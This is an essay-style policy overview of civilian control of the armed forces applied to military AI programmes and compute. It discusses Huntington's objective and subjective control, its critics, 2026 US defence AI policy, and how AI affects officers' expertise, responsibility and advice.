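# Civilian control of military AI programmes and the compute they use

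## What is civilian control, and what in a military AI programme is there to control?

Civilian control of the military is the rule that civilian authorities set the aims, limits and resources of the armed forces, and that officers obey. In a democracy, those civilians are elected officials and the people they appoint. Authoritarian governments also want civilian control. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has insisted since Mao that the party commands the army. The American historian Richard Kohn wrote in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997) that democracy requires civilian control, though civilian control can exist without democracy.

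The rule applies to military AI programmes as it does to ships and barracks. A military AI programme is an organised effort by or for the armed forces to build, buy or use AI. The AI may be office software, a system that proposes targets, or a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further orders.

States want civilian control because armed forces strong enough to defend a state are also strong enough to rule it. In *Right or Wrong?*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) describes the field's central concern as how to have a military that can protect society from its enemies but is obedient enough, and of the right size, not to threaten that society. A coup is the obvious failure of civilian control, but not the only one. *Beyond the Fallacy of Coup-ism*, an article on emerging democracies, criticises scholars for watching only for coups and defines civilian control as a certain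 distribution of decision-making power between civilian leaders and officers. That definition suits AI better, because officers could decide what a targeting system may do, or how much computing power to buy, without overthrowing the government.

Officers usually know more about war than ministers do. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, drawing on Feaver, holds that in a democracy civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they know less. Kohn's reason is that officers by profession attend to order and security, while a nation has other purposes as well. In principle, he held, civilians make or delegate every military decision, down to the punishment of a sentry who falls asleep on duty. In practice, war became too complicated for amateurs, and officers gained a good deal of autonomy. Kohn therefore treated civilian control as a matter of degree, judged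 by comparing how much civilians and officers influence actual decisions.

### Five means of control

Civilians have roughly five ways to control the military. One is to appoint and dismiss officers. President Truman, for example, removed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 after MacArthur kept publicly disagreeing with American strategy in Korea.

Civilian leaders can give orders and make law. On 5 June 2026, for example, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the US Department of Defense, which his administration calls the Department of War, to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

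Money is the third means of control. An appropriation is a law by which the legislature allows the government to spend public money for a stated purpose and period, and the US Constitution forbids any appropriation for armies that lasts longer than two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1*, traces the limit to the framers' mistrust of standing armies, whose funding elected representatives would have to renew every two years. More recently, a stopgap law of September 2026 held the Pentagon to the previous year's funding levels until 11 December and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), generally kept it from starting new programmes during that time. However, the executive branch reads the two-year rule as leaving the Army free to invest in equipment and supplies with money appropriated for longer periods, as the Congressional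 Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* explains. That reading would seem to cover computer hardware as well as artillery.

Civilians also control the military through information. Germany has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who investigates and reports directly to the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Civilians can also keep rival forces, so that an army considering revolt would face armed opposition. The American founders set up a militia separate from the standing army and let the states appoint its officers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Armies Clause* attributes this arrangement to fear of domestic tyranny.

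For an AI programme, money and information probably matter most. The state largely buys such a programme, and a legislature can't refuse to fund what it doesn't know about.

### A human in charge may be a soldier

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns human control, meaning a person's ability to direct or stop a machine. This differs from civilian control. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let "commanders and operators", who are usually military personnel, exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

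Tight human control of a military AI system doesn't guarantee civilian control. Suppose a general personally approves every strike the system proposes, but also chose the aims of the campaign, the kinds of target the system looks for and the number of bystanders' deaths to accept. If the government learned of all this from the newspapers, civilians would control nothing. Civilian control is also possible when no human approves each shot. An elected government might order, with the legislature's money and informed consent, a missile defence that fires faster than anyone could approve. Civilians would then have decided everything except the moment of firing, which no human would have decided.

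The two support each other in places. If an officer must approve a strike, civilians can question and punish that officer afterwards. The draft rules that Liang describes, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, would also require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, which an inspector could review later.

Approving a decision gives a person less control, though, if someone else has drawn up the choices. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, with AI tools helping to rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Even if a person approved every target, we would still not know who had decided what the tools could propose. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human oversight becomes fragile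 when an outside company controls the options, refusals and defaults from which the person in the loop chooses.

### Which civilians?

A president or prime minister commands the armed forces, while a legislature makes law for them and approves their funding. Kohn wanted the military to answer to both, because accountability to a legislature forces governments to justify budgets and air mistakes in public. But he also warned that officers can learn to play one civilian authority off against another. Samuel Huntington (1956) had been harsher in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, arguing that the framers provided for civilian control in the only form known in the eighteenth century, and that their Constitution obstructed it in the twentieth.

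Control by the executive can be strong where control by the legislature is weak, and this combination is the usual one. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, compared fifteen democracies and found that only the Bundestag matched the US Congress in information, interest and influence. Many members of defence committees elsewhere cannot see classified material. The Chilean legislators they interviewed were still trying to find out how much the military spent. In Canada, party discipline usually suppresses legislative oversight, yet officers still take orders from the cabinet.

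The United States in 2026 shows that the executive can exercise civilian control of the military with little oversight from the legislature. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, a commentary that argues Congress's side, complains that the administration removed senior civilian and uniformed leaders at an unprecedented pace and fought in Venezuela, the Caribbean and Iran with little congressional oversight. Dismissing generals is civilian control in its plainest form, so the complaint is that Congress had little say in how the administration used that control.

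For AI, the split depends on where a rule comes from. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the civilian who heads the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). It set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that no act of Congress imposes. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the executive can rewrite it and perhaps waive parts of it. The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the board could not waive it. But the bill stalled in July, when a motion to take it up failed by 50 votes to 46, Greenberg Traurig reports. The drafts expire if Congress does not finish a defence bill by 3 January 2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing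 AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon still wants Congress to grant legal authorities for the command.

### What there is to control

Hegseth's memorandum lists the foundations of a military AI programme as infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent. Narrowing infrastructure to computing and adding the supplier gives six things civilians might want a say in.

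The first things to control are a programme's goals and permitted uses. Hegseth's seven lead projects include battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and giving three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. He also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Under that wording, the only limits on a system's use are those set by law, so a legislature that has passed few laws on military AI has, in effect, permitted a great deal.

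The model is the trained system, and it changes often. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, so a civilian who examined and approved one version may soon be responsible for another that nobody has examined as closely.

The data includes two decades of records from military and intelligence operations. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office may now order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. The memorandum also calls for special hiring and pay, and directs every service chief and combatant commander to name an officer or official to lead on AI. Control over people still works much as it always has, through the power of appointment.

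Hegseth's list omits suppliers, although his plans include them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces increasingly rely on publicly available cloud computing, foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to their own needs) and civilian researchers, which makes civilian and military assets harder to tell apart. Suppliers may set their own limits on how their products are used. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. A company's executives are civilians, but they are unelected, and their veto is not civilian control in the sense meant here.

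The remaining thing to control is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing that this equipment delivers. The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers have it predict the next fragment of a text, compare the prediction with the real fragment, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment.

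Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need some 475 years, while 5,000 of them working together would finish in about five weeks. They would be housed in a data centre because they need fast connections to one another, a great deal of power, and cooling.

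Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment it reads or writes, so our imaginary chip needs half a second for a thousand-fragment answer. If each of the Pentagon's three million staff asked for fifty such answers a day, they would keep nearly 900 chips busy around the clock. A real service would need more, since chips rarely reach that speed when answering requests and people tend to ask during working hours. A military that only runs other people's models can spread this work over many sites, but one that trains its own large models needs thousands of chips at once.

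This equipment is much easier to count than software. A chip is in one place at a time, and it has a maker, a buyer and normally an invoice. Several thousand together need a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. The imaginary model would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. A person with access could copy it and leave the original in place, so an auditor could not be sure of having found every copy. Further training can also change what the model does with no outward sign.

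Civilians who count chips still learn only how much processing the armed forces could do, not what they use it for, because the same machines can handle both payroll and targeting. A military that rents its processing may also own few chips to count. Hegseth's memorandum proposes to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI.

Huntington distinguished between securing officers' obedience by giving them a professional sphere of their own and by tying them to a particular civilian group or ideology. It is far from clear which kind of control suits AI. It is also unclear whether compute, which armed forces can own and others will pay for, could free a military from the civilians who control its budget.

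## What are objective and subjective control, and has the distinction held up?

Samuel Huntington distinguished objective from subjective civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Objective control gives officers a professional sphere of their own in return for staying out of politics, while subjective control ties them to a particular civilian group, institution or ideology. The United States had begun to keep very large forces in peacetime, and Huntington wanted to know how a country could make such forces obedient without making them worse at fighting.

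Many early reviewers disliked the book, partly because Huntington admired the Prussian officer corps, but soldiers took it up. Risa Brooks's *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) quotes a former commandant of the US Army War College who wrote that American soldiers are "raised on Huntingtonian logic" from their time as junior lieutenants. The Australian Army's professional education site, The Cove, lists the book as mandatory reading for majors. Many of the officers who will run military AI programmes have therefore learned from Huntington, directly or at second hand, what civilians may ask of them.

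### Huntington's argument

Huntington started from the claim that officers belong to a profession, as doctors and lawyers do. He defined a profession by its expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is the "management of violence", which means organising and training a force, planning its operations and directing it in combat. Firing a rifle, as a private does, is using violence rather than managing it. Responsibility means that officers owe their skill to society and may not sell it to the highest bidder. Corporateness is the sense of belonging to a distinct group with its own schools, ranks and entry requirements. A handbook for American officers (NDU Press, 2017) keeps these three criteria but treats Huntington's restriction of the profession to officers as out of date.

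By this standard, neither the mercenaries of early modern Europe nor the aristocrats who replaced them were professionals. Huntington dated the change to the nineteenth century, when Prussia began to rely on men of ordinary talent with superior education and organisation. He also thought that people who prepare for war all their lives come to expect conflict, put the group before the individual and prize obedience above other virtues, an outlook he called conservative realism.

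Huntington argued that the simplest way for civilians to control an army is to increase their own power over it. But civilians are never a single group with the same aims, so in practice some gain power at the expense of others. He called this subjective control and described three forms of it.

One form of subjective control works through an institution. In seventeenth-century England, Parliament fought the Crown for command of the army in the name of civilian control, although the king was as much a civilian authority as Parliament. Another form works through social class. European aristocrats and the rising middle class each wanted an officer corps that shared their interests, and each could call its own dominance civilian control. In the third form, people identify civilian control with a constitution, usually a democratic one. Huntington objected that officers can lawfully gain great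 political influence in a democracy, while dictators have kept officers weak with party armies, political commissars and secret police. The Chinese Communist Party's command of its army is a current example of subjective control.

In each form of subjective control, civilians try to make the armed forces resemble themselves. Huntington wrote that this makes the military "the mirror of the state" (quoted in Peter Kasurak, *Huntington in Canada*, 2022). Objective control "militarizes" the military and makes it the state's tool. Civilians decide whether to fight and for what, and they leave officers to plan and conduct the operations. Officers who spend their careers this way become good at war and acquire neither the taste nor the skill for politics, which makes them, in Huntington's words, "politically sterile and neutral". Since they belong to no faction, they will serve whichever one lawfully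 governs.

Under subjective control, a government might promote officers for loyalty to the ruling party. It gets generals it can trust, but it passes over some better commanders, and the generals it promotes have a personal interest in keeping the party in power. Mackubin Thomas Owens reports in *Democracy at Arms* that Huntington concluded subjective control damages military effectiveness and leads to failure on the battlefield. Objective control was meant to avoid this trade-off. Huntington's theory depends on the claim that the professionalism that makes officers good at war would also make them obey.

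Huntington argued that officers can keep to military matters only if society tolerates their values. He thought American liberalism was too hostile to soldiers for this, and he hoped the country would become more conservative.

### Legal limits are not the same as subjective control

Huntington distinguished subjective from objective control by whether a measure ties officers to one civilian group against its rivals. Some summaries of the book misread this as a distinction between having and lacking legal and institutional restrictions on the armed forces. A law that requires promotion on merit and bars serving officers from party office serves objective control, even though it restricts the armed forces a good deal. A president who fills the high command with political friends is exercising subjective control, though this may require no new law.

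The Senate committee's draft rule on autonomous weapons would require such systems to record how they select targets. It would bind officers under any president without requiring them to favour anyone, so it is hardly subjective control. An officer trained in Huntington's ideas might still resent it, because it regulates the design and use of weapons, which Huntington wanted to leave largely to the profession. A legal limit can therefore reduce officers' autonomy without tying them to a faction.

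The misreading is partly understandable, since Huntington did complain about American law. In his 1956 article on the Constitution, he described the separation of powers as a standing invitation to military leaders to enter political conflicts. On this account, the trouble is that the Constitution gives officers two masters, whom they can play off against each other (as Kohn also warned), rather than the number of rules they must follow.

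### Professional pride can bring officers into politics

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer attacked the central claim, arguing that professionalism can itself give officers a motive to intervene. Officers who see themselves as servants of the nation may come to distinguish it from the government of the day and conclude that the government is harming it. They may also believe that only they are competent to judge how large the army should be or what weapons it needs, and resist civilians who decide otherwise. Finer added that professional soldiers dislike being used against their fellow citizens, so a government that orders them to suppress its opponents may provoke them into removing it.

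Something other than skill must then keep skilled officers obedient. Finer thought it was a belief in the supremacy of civilian government, which an officer might hold or lack regardless of how professional he was.

Brazil's history supports his argument. The political scientist Alfred Stepan described how Brazilian officers, preparing to fight insurgents at home, studied economics and politics at their war college and grew confident that they could run the country. They seized power in 1964 and held it for 21 years. Scholars have observed officers in Latin America, Asia and elsewhere justifying political action as a defence of their professional mandate, a pattern for which Brooks cites both Finer and Stepan.

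Huntington's supporters can answer that the Brazilians stopped being professionals in his sense once they took up economics. Huntington said something similar of the Japanese officers who dominated their government before 1945, whom he considered deficient in professional spirit. But if officers stop counting as professionals whenever they enter politics, no coup could be evidence against the theory. Brooks likewise complains that Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of the political behaviour it was meant to prevent.

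Another danger is that officers may obey too well. Huntington expected truly professional officers to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". The law professor Rob Atkinson writes in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* (2023) that this sounds suspiciously like the Nuremberg defence, the plea of Nazi defendants that they had followed orders. Huntington had already written that an officer ordered to commit an atrocity owes obedience as a soldier and disobedience as a man, and he expected the officer to obey in all but the most extreme cases.

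Atkinson thinks Huntington left out half of professional duty. Professionals must not use their knowledge for their own ends, but they must also keep their clients from abusing it, so in Atkinson's view an officer should disobey civilians who betray the public's trust. But coup leaders commonly say the government has betrayed the public's trust. A narrower duty to refuse plainly illegal orders is safer, since a court can later decide whether the officer was right. That duty would not help much where there is little law, as is still the case for military AI in the United States.

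### The border between politics and military work

Huntington's bargain requires officers and civilians to agree on where military matters end and political ones begin. He soon had reason to doubt that they could. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), he wrote that new technology and the strategy of deterrence had required new methods of civilian control and given the armed forces a new role in making national policy. Deterrence works by influencing what an enemy believes, so even placing a missile is a political act.

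The sociologist Morris Janowitz had drawn a more radical conclusion in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He agreed that officers should keep out of party politics, but he regarded other political roles as unavoidable and sometimes proper, and he wanted education and a code of "military honor" to prepare officers for them. *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) describes Huntington's profession as politically neutral, separate from society and focused on achieving victory efficiently without regard to other considerations. It describes Janowitz's as politically sensitive, part of society and using measured force to achieve workable international relations.

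Janowitz's officer is better suited to limited wars, in which killing the wrong people can defeat the purpose of fighting. But officers who share society's values may also become partisan if society splits into hostile parties. American officers have become more partisan since the 1970s, mostly as Republicans, according to research that Brooks summarises. They were trained on Huntington's principles, so keeping officers apart from society did not prevent this. Janowitz also still relied on officers' own professional ethic to keep them obedient, which Finer had already identified as the weakness.

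In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, studied four civilian leaders in major wars: Abraham Lincoln of the United States, Georges Clemenceau of France, Winston Churchill of Britain and David Ben-Gurion of Israel. All four questioned their generals closely on matters that objective control would leave to the military. Ben-Gurion, for example, spent much of the spring of 1947 interviewing commanders of the Haganah, the Jewish militia in Palestine, to learn what it would need for the war he expected.

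Cohen called this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which soldier and statesman speak bluntly to each other and the statesman has the last word. The four leaders rarely dictated tactics, but they kept asking questions until they understood the answers, and they replaced commanders who did not satisfy them. Cohen favoured this approach because small military choices can have large political effects. Generals also disagree among themselves, so a civilian who defers to "the military view" is often deferring to only one general.

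Cohen's evidence is limited because he picked leaders who succeeded. Hitler also questioned and overruled his generals, with disastrous results for Germany. Cohen's cases show that civilians can inquire into operations without losing the war, but not that inquiry wins wars or how a civilian with less talent than Churchill should behave.

*Effective Advice in Decisions for War*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, makes a similar criticism about the period before a war. It argues that objective control makes it harder to assess accurately what a war would involve, and that such misjudgements explain many of the problems in recent wars. It proposes "Open Debate", in which civilian and military leaders discuss expert advice from several institutions before deciding.

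Targeting software makes the border between military and political decisions harder to draw. Someone must decide how confident a system has to be before it proposes a building as a target. A lower threshold will generally put more wrong buildings on the list. A minister who leaves the threshold to officers because it looks like an engineering setting therefore also lets them decide how many bystanders may die. Cohen would advise the minister to ask how the officers chose it.

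### Norms that work against themselves

Brooks examined what happens to officers who take Huntington seriously. One of her examples is General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan when President Obama reviewed the war in 2009. McChrystal and other senior officers pressed for a large and controversial increase in troops. Ten years later he said that perhaps he should have made do with fewer, but that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives.

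Brooks thinks this remark shows how narrowly its speaker understood his role. An officer who thinks policy is someone else's job may recommend a plan without ever asking whether the president can sustain it. If the war goes badly, he can blame civilians for not supplying what he asked for. Officers trained this way can win battles while the strategy fails, because strategy lies between the political and military spheres and Huntington did not clearly assign it to either.

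Civilians suffer too. Officers expect to receive a clear objective and then work out how to achieve it. General Martin Dempsey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Obama, observed that elected officials first ask what options they have and then settle the objective. This can look like incompetence to an officer who has learned that civilians set objectives and soldiers decide how to achieve them. Brooks thinks the same lesson also makes civilian questions about operations seem like intrusions.

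Huntington gave some support to that feeling. He imagined a statesman giving a militarily absurd order on a matter with no political side. In that case, he wrote, "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience". Few real orders would meet so strict a condition. Even so, the passage allows officers to refuse a civilian's order in some cases and leaves them to judge which cases qualify.

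Brooks finds that an officer who believes professionals are by definition apolitical may not notice when he acts politically. Resignation in protest is the clearest case. A general who resigns over a president's decision may think he is only following his conscience, but he makes the decision more politically damaging for the president. In surveys of veterans who had held senior positions, 28 per cent in the late 1990s thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service over an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 serving army officers and found that a quarter thought it appropriate for serving personnel to criticise elected officials in public.

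These figures show that Huntington's norms have not produced the officers he described, but not that the norms caused the trouble. The two surveys of veterans were fifteen years apart, with two long wars in between, and the respondents were no longer serving. Officers who feel free to criticise a president are breaking Huntington's rule, so one could equally conclude that they had absorbed too little of his thinking. Brooks's explanation of how an officer who believes in the norms might overlook his own politics is plausible, but testing it would require surveying officers about both their beliefs and their conduct.

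Brooks has more direct evidence about civilians. In his first term President Trump gave commanders more freedom to order raids and air strikes in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, and said that he was letting the military do its job. Brooks treats this as objective control in practice, whether Trump took the idea from officers or simply wanted their goodwill. The public also received less information during this period. From October 2017 the command in Afghanistan kept secret its figures on the casualties and performance of Afghan government forces, although much of the more than $120 billion spent on reconstruction had gone to training them. By 2019 it had stopped assessing how many districts the Taliban controlled.

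Brooks's point is that nobody disobeyed the president in any of this. She distinguishes civilian authority, the power to give an order and have it obeyed, from civilian control, which also requires civilians to know whether military activity serves their purposes. Delegation can weaken control without reducing authority.

### Canada, where politicians refused the bargain

Canada is close to a test case for Huntington's warning about subjective control. Kasurak shows that Canadian officers have argued since 1963 for a sphere of their own, while politicians and the public largely ignored them. Huntington strongly influenced these officers. Two Canadian military authors whom Kasurak quotes judged that *The Soldier and the State* was probably the only work on military professionalism most officers knew, and that few had read it thoroughly.

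Kasurak found 25 articles and papers on civil–military relations by serving and retired officers, published between 1971 and 2009, and compared their recurring complaints with moments of crisis. One complaint was "civilianization", the officers' term for the spread of civilian managers and methods through the defence establishment after the government merged military headquarters with the civilian department in 1972. Another crisis came after Canadian soldiers tortured and killed a Somali teenager in 1993, which led to a public inquiry into the forces. Legislation on diversity then required the forces to become more like Canadian society. In Kasurak's account, subjective control prevailed each time.

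He also finds that it caused problems for both sides. Civilians faced shirking, Peter Feaver's term for military conduct that departs from what civilians asked for, and the armed forces became alienated from Canadian society. Huntington would have expected both problems. He would have had more trouble explaining how Canadian governments stayed firmly in charge for half a century while denying officers the autonomy that, in his theory, makes obedience secure.

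The Canadian case may also be a poor fit for Huntington's definition. He had in mind one civilian group that uses the army against its rivals. A law that opens the ranks to women and minorities brings the army closer to society as a whole, and rival parties can support it. This looks more like Janowitz's integration than like a party packing the high command. If so, the case is better evidence of what officers do when they want autonomy and can't get it than of what happens when a faction captures an army.

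### The defenders' replies

In 2003, when many American academics were warning that civilian control had dangerously eroded, Richard Hooker wrote in *Soldiers of the State* that their criticism was largely inaccurate and "badly overwrought". He accepted that there is tension between officers and civilians, but said it doesn't prove that officers are overstepping their bounds. This is a fair warning against treating every quarrel over troop numbers as a constitutional emergency. It has less force against Brooks, who worried that officers and the president agreed too easily during the Trump years.

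Owens concedes more, accepting that part of Huntington's theory failed. Huntington thought that the United States would have to move away from liberalism to keep its forces strong enough for the Cold War, but the country prevailed without doing so. In a version of the argument from the Ashbrook Center (2007), Owens maintains that the book's best insights do not depend on the flawed parts of the model. He identifies these insights as the distinction between civilian and military, the subordination of the armed forces, and the importance of professionalism. The defence is sound as far as it goes, but it covers ideas that are common ground in the field and that Janowitz and Cohen would also accept. The dispute is over Huntington's own addition, the claim that autonomy produces obedience.

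Donald Travis (2017), in *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations*, tries to rescue objective control by limiting it to certain conditions and operations. He observes that the United States fights several kinds of conflict at once and that one pattern of relations can't suit them all. His "pragmatic civilian control" combines objective control with Janowitz's ideas and with the American philosophical tradition of judging practices by their consequences. In a large conventional war with an agreed aim, for instance, civilians might reasonably leave much of the fighting to the generals. They could not reasonably do so in a campaign against insurgents, where a single raid may turn a province against the government.

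This fits the evidence better than a universal rule does. But somebody has to decide which kind of conflict is under way and how much freedom officers should have in it. If officers decide, they set the limits of their own autonomy. If civilians decide and can change their minds as the war changes, the military sphere lasts only as long as they allow it, which is close to Cohen's position.

Feaver has moved a little towards Huntington's view. His theory, which stresses monitoring and punishment, was partly a response to Huntington's trust in professional norms. In 2025, Feaver judged that his earlier critique had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, and he emphasised that norms matter. He also holds that civilians have the right to be wrong, meaning that officers should carry out a lawful decision even when they think it is mistaken. Huntington mostly agreed, except in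 the few cases where professional standards could justify a refusal.

### A useful description and a disputed prediction

The distinction has held up well as a description of two strategies. Observers can use it to judge whether a measure gives officers a protected field of work or binds them to a particular person or group. Governments mix the two, and one can grow into the other. Dale Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, found that subjective control fit the Soviet army of the early 1920s, when the party did not trust its officers. As officers came to share the regime's values, the relationship increasingly resembled objective control. The party could relax its control because loyalty to it had become part of being a good officer. An army can therefore look professional and self-governing while still being tied to a party.

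The prediction that objective control produces both obedience and strength has held up less well. Brazil shows that professional officers can seize power, and Canada shows that a government can stay in charge without granting its officers much autonomy. The war leaders Cohen studied interfered with their generals' decisions and won. These cases make it hard to believe that autonomy is either necessary or sufficient for obedience. They don't prove that autonomy is harmful, and Canada's record of shirking suggests that refusing it has drawbacks.

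Better evidence will be difficult to get because, as Michael Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) points out, analysts disagree about how to define and measure civil–military relations. Disputes usually set one coalition of civilians and officers against another, rather than all the civilians against all the officers, and it is unclear which side would have to win for civilian control to have succeeded. In a dispute over an AI programme, for example, the Pentagon's civilian leaders and its commanders might both want fewer restrictions while members of Congress wanted more. Huntington's theory requires the officers to obey civilians but does not specify which ones.

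## Can professional self-restraint work when machines do military work?

Huntington trusted officers to restrain themselves because long training gave them expertise, a sense of responsibility and membership in a profession with its own standards. Software has no such training, and most of the people who write it are not officers. When a machine takes over an officer's task, the profession's discipline still covers that task only if an officer keeps real control over how the machine does it.

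### Expertise, responsibility and corporateness

Huntington's idea of military expertise covers work such as defending an aircraft-carrier group, which officers under the group's commander now coordinate. Brooks, in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, imagines a commander who bypasses those officers by telling an AI system to "protect the carrier". Someone would still have to decide what the system treats as a threat and how close it lets an unknown aircraft come, but engineers would settle much of that months earlier, when they chose the training data and tested the system. The expertise needed to defend the carrier would then be split between the commander, who knows the enemy, and the supplier's engineers, who know how the system tends to fail.

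The profession might also lose its means of training experts. Officers learn to command a fleet by doing smaller jobs first. If software takes over the smaller jobs, future admirals will have to judge the output of systems whose work they have never done.

Brooks expects some officers to resist losing their exclusive field. She cites the precedent of General Matthew Ridgway, who campaigned in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation, which relied on the threat of nuclear attack. Ridgway feared that the strategy would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. AI could likewise draw officers into politics to defend their profession, although Huntington thought that being professionals would keep them out of politics.

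Responsibility becomes harder to assign when an officer approves what software proposes. An officer who receives 200 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a strike kills the wrong people, the officer can point to the system's high rating of the target, and the engineer can reply that an officer approved the strike. Giordano and Annett (2026) warn in *Controlling Command* that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement. An officer might, for example, stop regarding the decision as his own.

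The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, has published a possible remedy called SYNTHComm. In this model, a human evaluates the system's work, and an archive records what the system did and what its operators told it. Its designers accept some delay in return for better judgement. The archive would help a court or a minister find out what happened. But it would not give the officer more than three minutes per target unless commanders also accepted fewer strikes.

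Corporateness, the sense of shared identity among members of a profession, would weaken most if contractors ran the systems from day to day. Officers depend on the profession for their rank and career, and usually for the respect of people they have served with for years. A contractor's engineer works for a manager under an employment contract and may leave for a better-paid job.

Brooks cites Stephen Gerras and Leonard Wong, who observe that military subordinates rarely assert themselves against superiors, whereas people in technology firms challenge theirs more freely. That willingness could sometimes help civilian control, since an engineer might report an abuse that a lieutenant would let pass. But the engineer would be acting on personal conviction or company policy, and Huntington's theory gives civilians no reason to rely on either.

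### Military advice and the assumptions behind it

In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". The Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed this as "wildly off the mark". The estimate was easy to dismiss because it rested on one general's experience. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects AI analysis of past wars to make such advice more credible and therefore harder to overrule. Politicians would still have the legal authority to decide. But the American public trusts officers more than politicians, and a minister who wrongly rejected the official analysis would face serious consequences. Echevarria thinks the result could be military supremacy in practice, even if nobody intended it.

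His forecast depends on the analysis being good. He admits that past and present circumstances never fully match, and wars are too rare and too varied to provide much data. Advice might therefore gain authority without becoming much more accurate.

Suppose a model estimates how many troops it would take to occupy a country of 25 million people. The answer is 500,000 if it assumes 20 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants, and 250,000 if it assumes ten. A minister who can see the assumption can ask where it came from, change it and run the model again, which is more than anyone could do with Shinseki's experience. But if the minister receives only the final number, he or she is worse off than someone who can question a general. A system that has learned from hundreds of past campaigns may also contain no single ratio to change. Civilians could still change the inputs and see how the answer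 changes, if the military gave them access.

Brooks worries about recommendations that nobody can explain. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo program made a move so strange that its opponent, the Go champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it, and AlphaGo won that game. Civilians who received an equally baffling military recommendation would have no quick way to tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake. Brooks adds that civilians may suspect officers of using the technology to justify a strategy they already preferred.

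Civilians could buy their own analysis, as both Brooks and Echevarria expect. Echevarria foresees an arms race in which each side tries to outdo the other's models, and the company with the best record joins the discussion as a third party. He also imagines the military punishing commanders who ignored the official analysis. Civilians need to hear officers' doubts about the model more than they need another forecast, but such punishment would give those officers a career reason to keep quiet.

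### Lindsay's case that AI needs institutions

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that machines will replace officers on the scale many people expect. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he distinguishes substitutes, which take over a job, from complements, which become more valuable when something else gets cheaper. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage, but it also required roads, garages and petrol stations. Computers likewise created much work for people who design, connect and repair them. On this reasoning, cheaper machine analysis should increase the need for officers who can decide what to ask and recognise a bad answer.

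Lindsay also argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plentiful data and many chances to train their systems, and because they work under the rule of law. Armed forces at war have few of these advantages. He therefore expects those that adopt AI to build more elaborate procedures around it, and to use it more in orderly settings than in chaotic ones.

His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Engineers couldn't test it under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to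 ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

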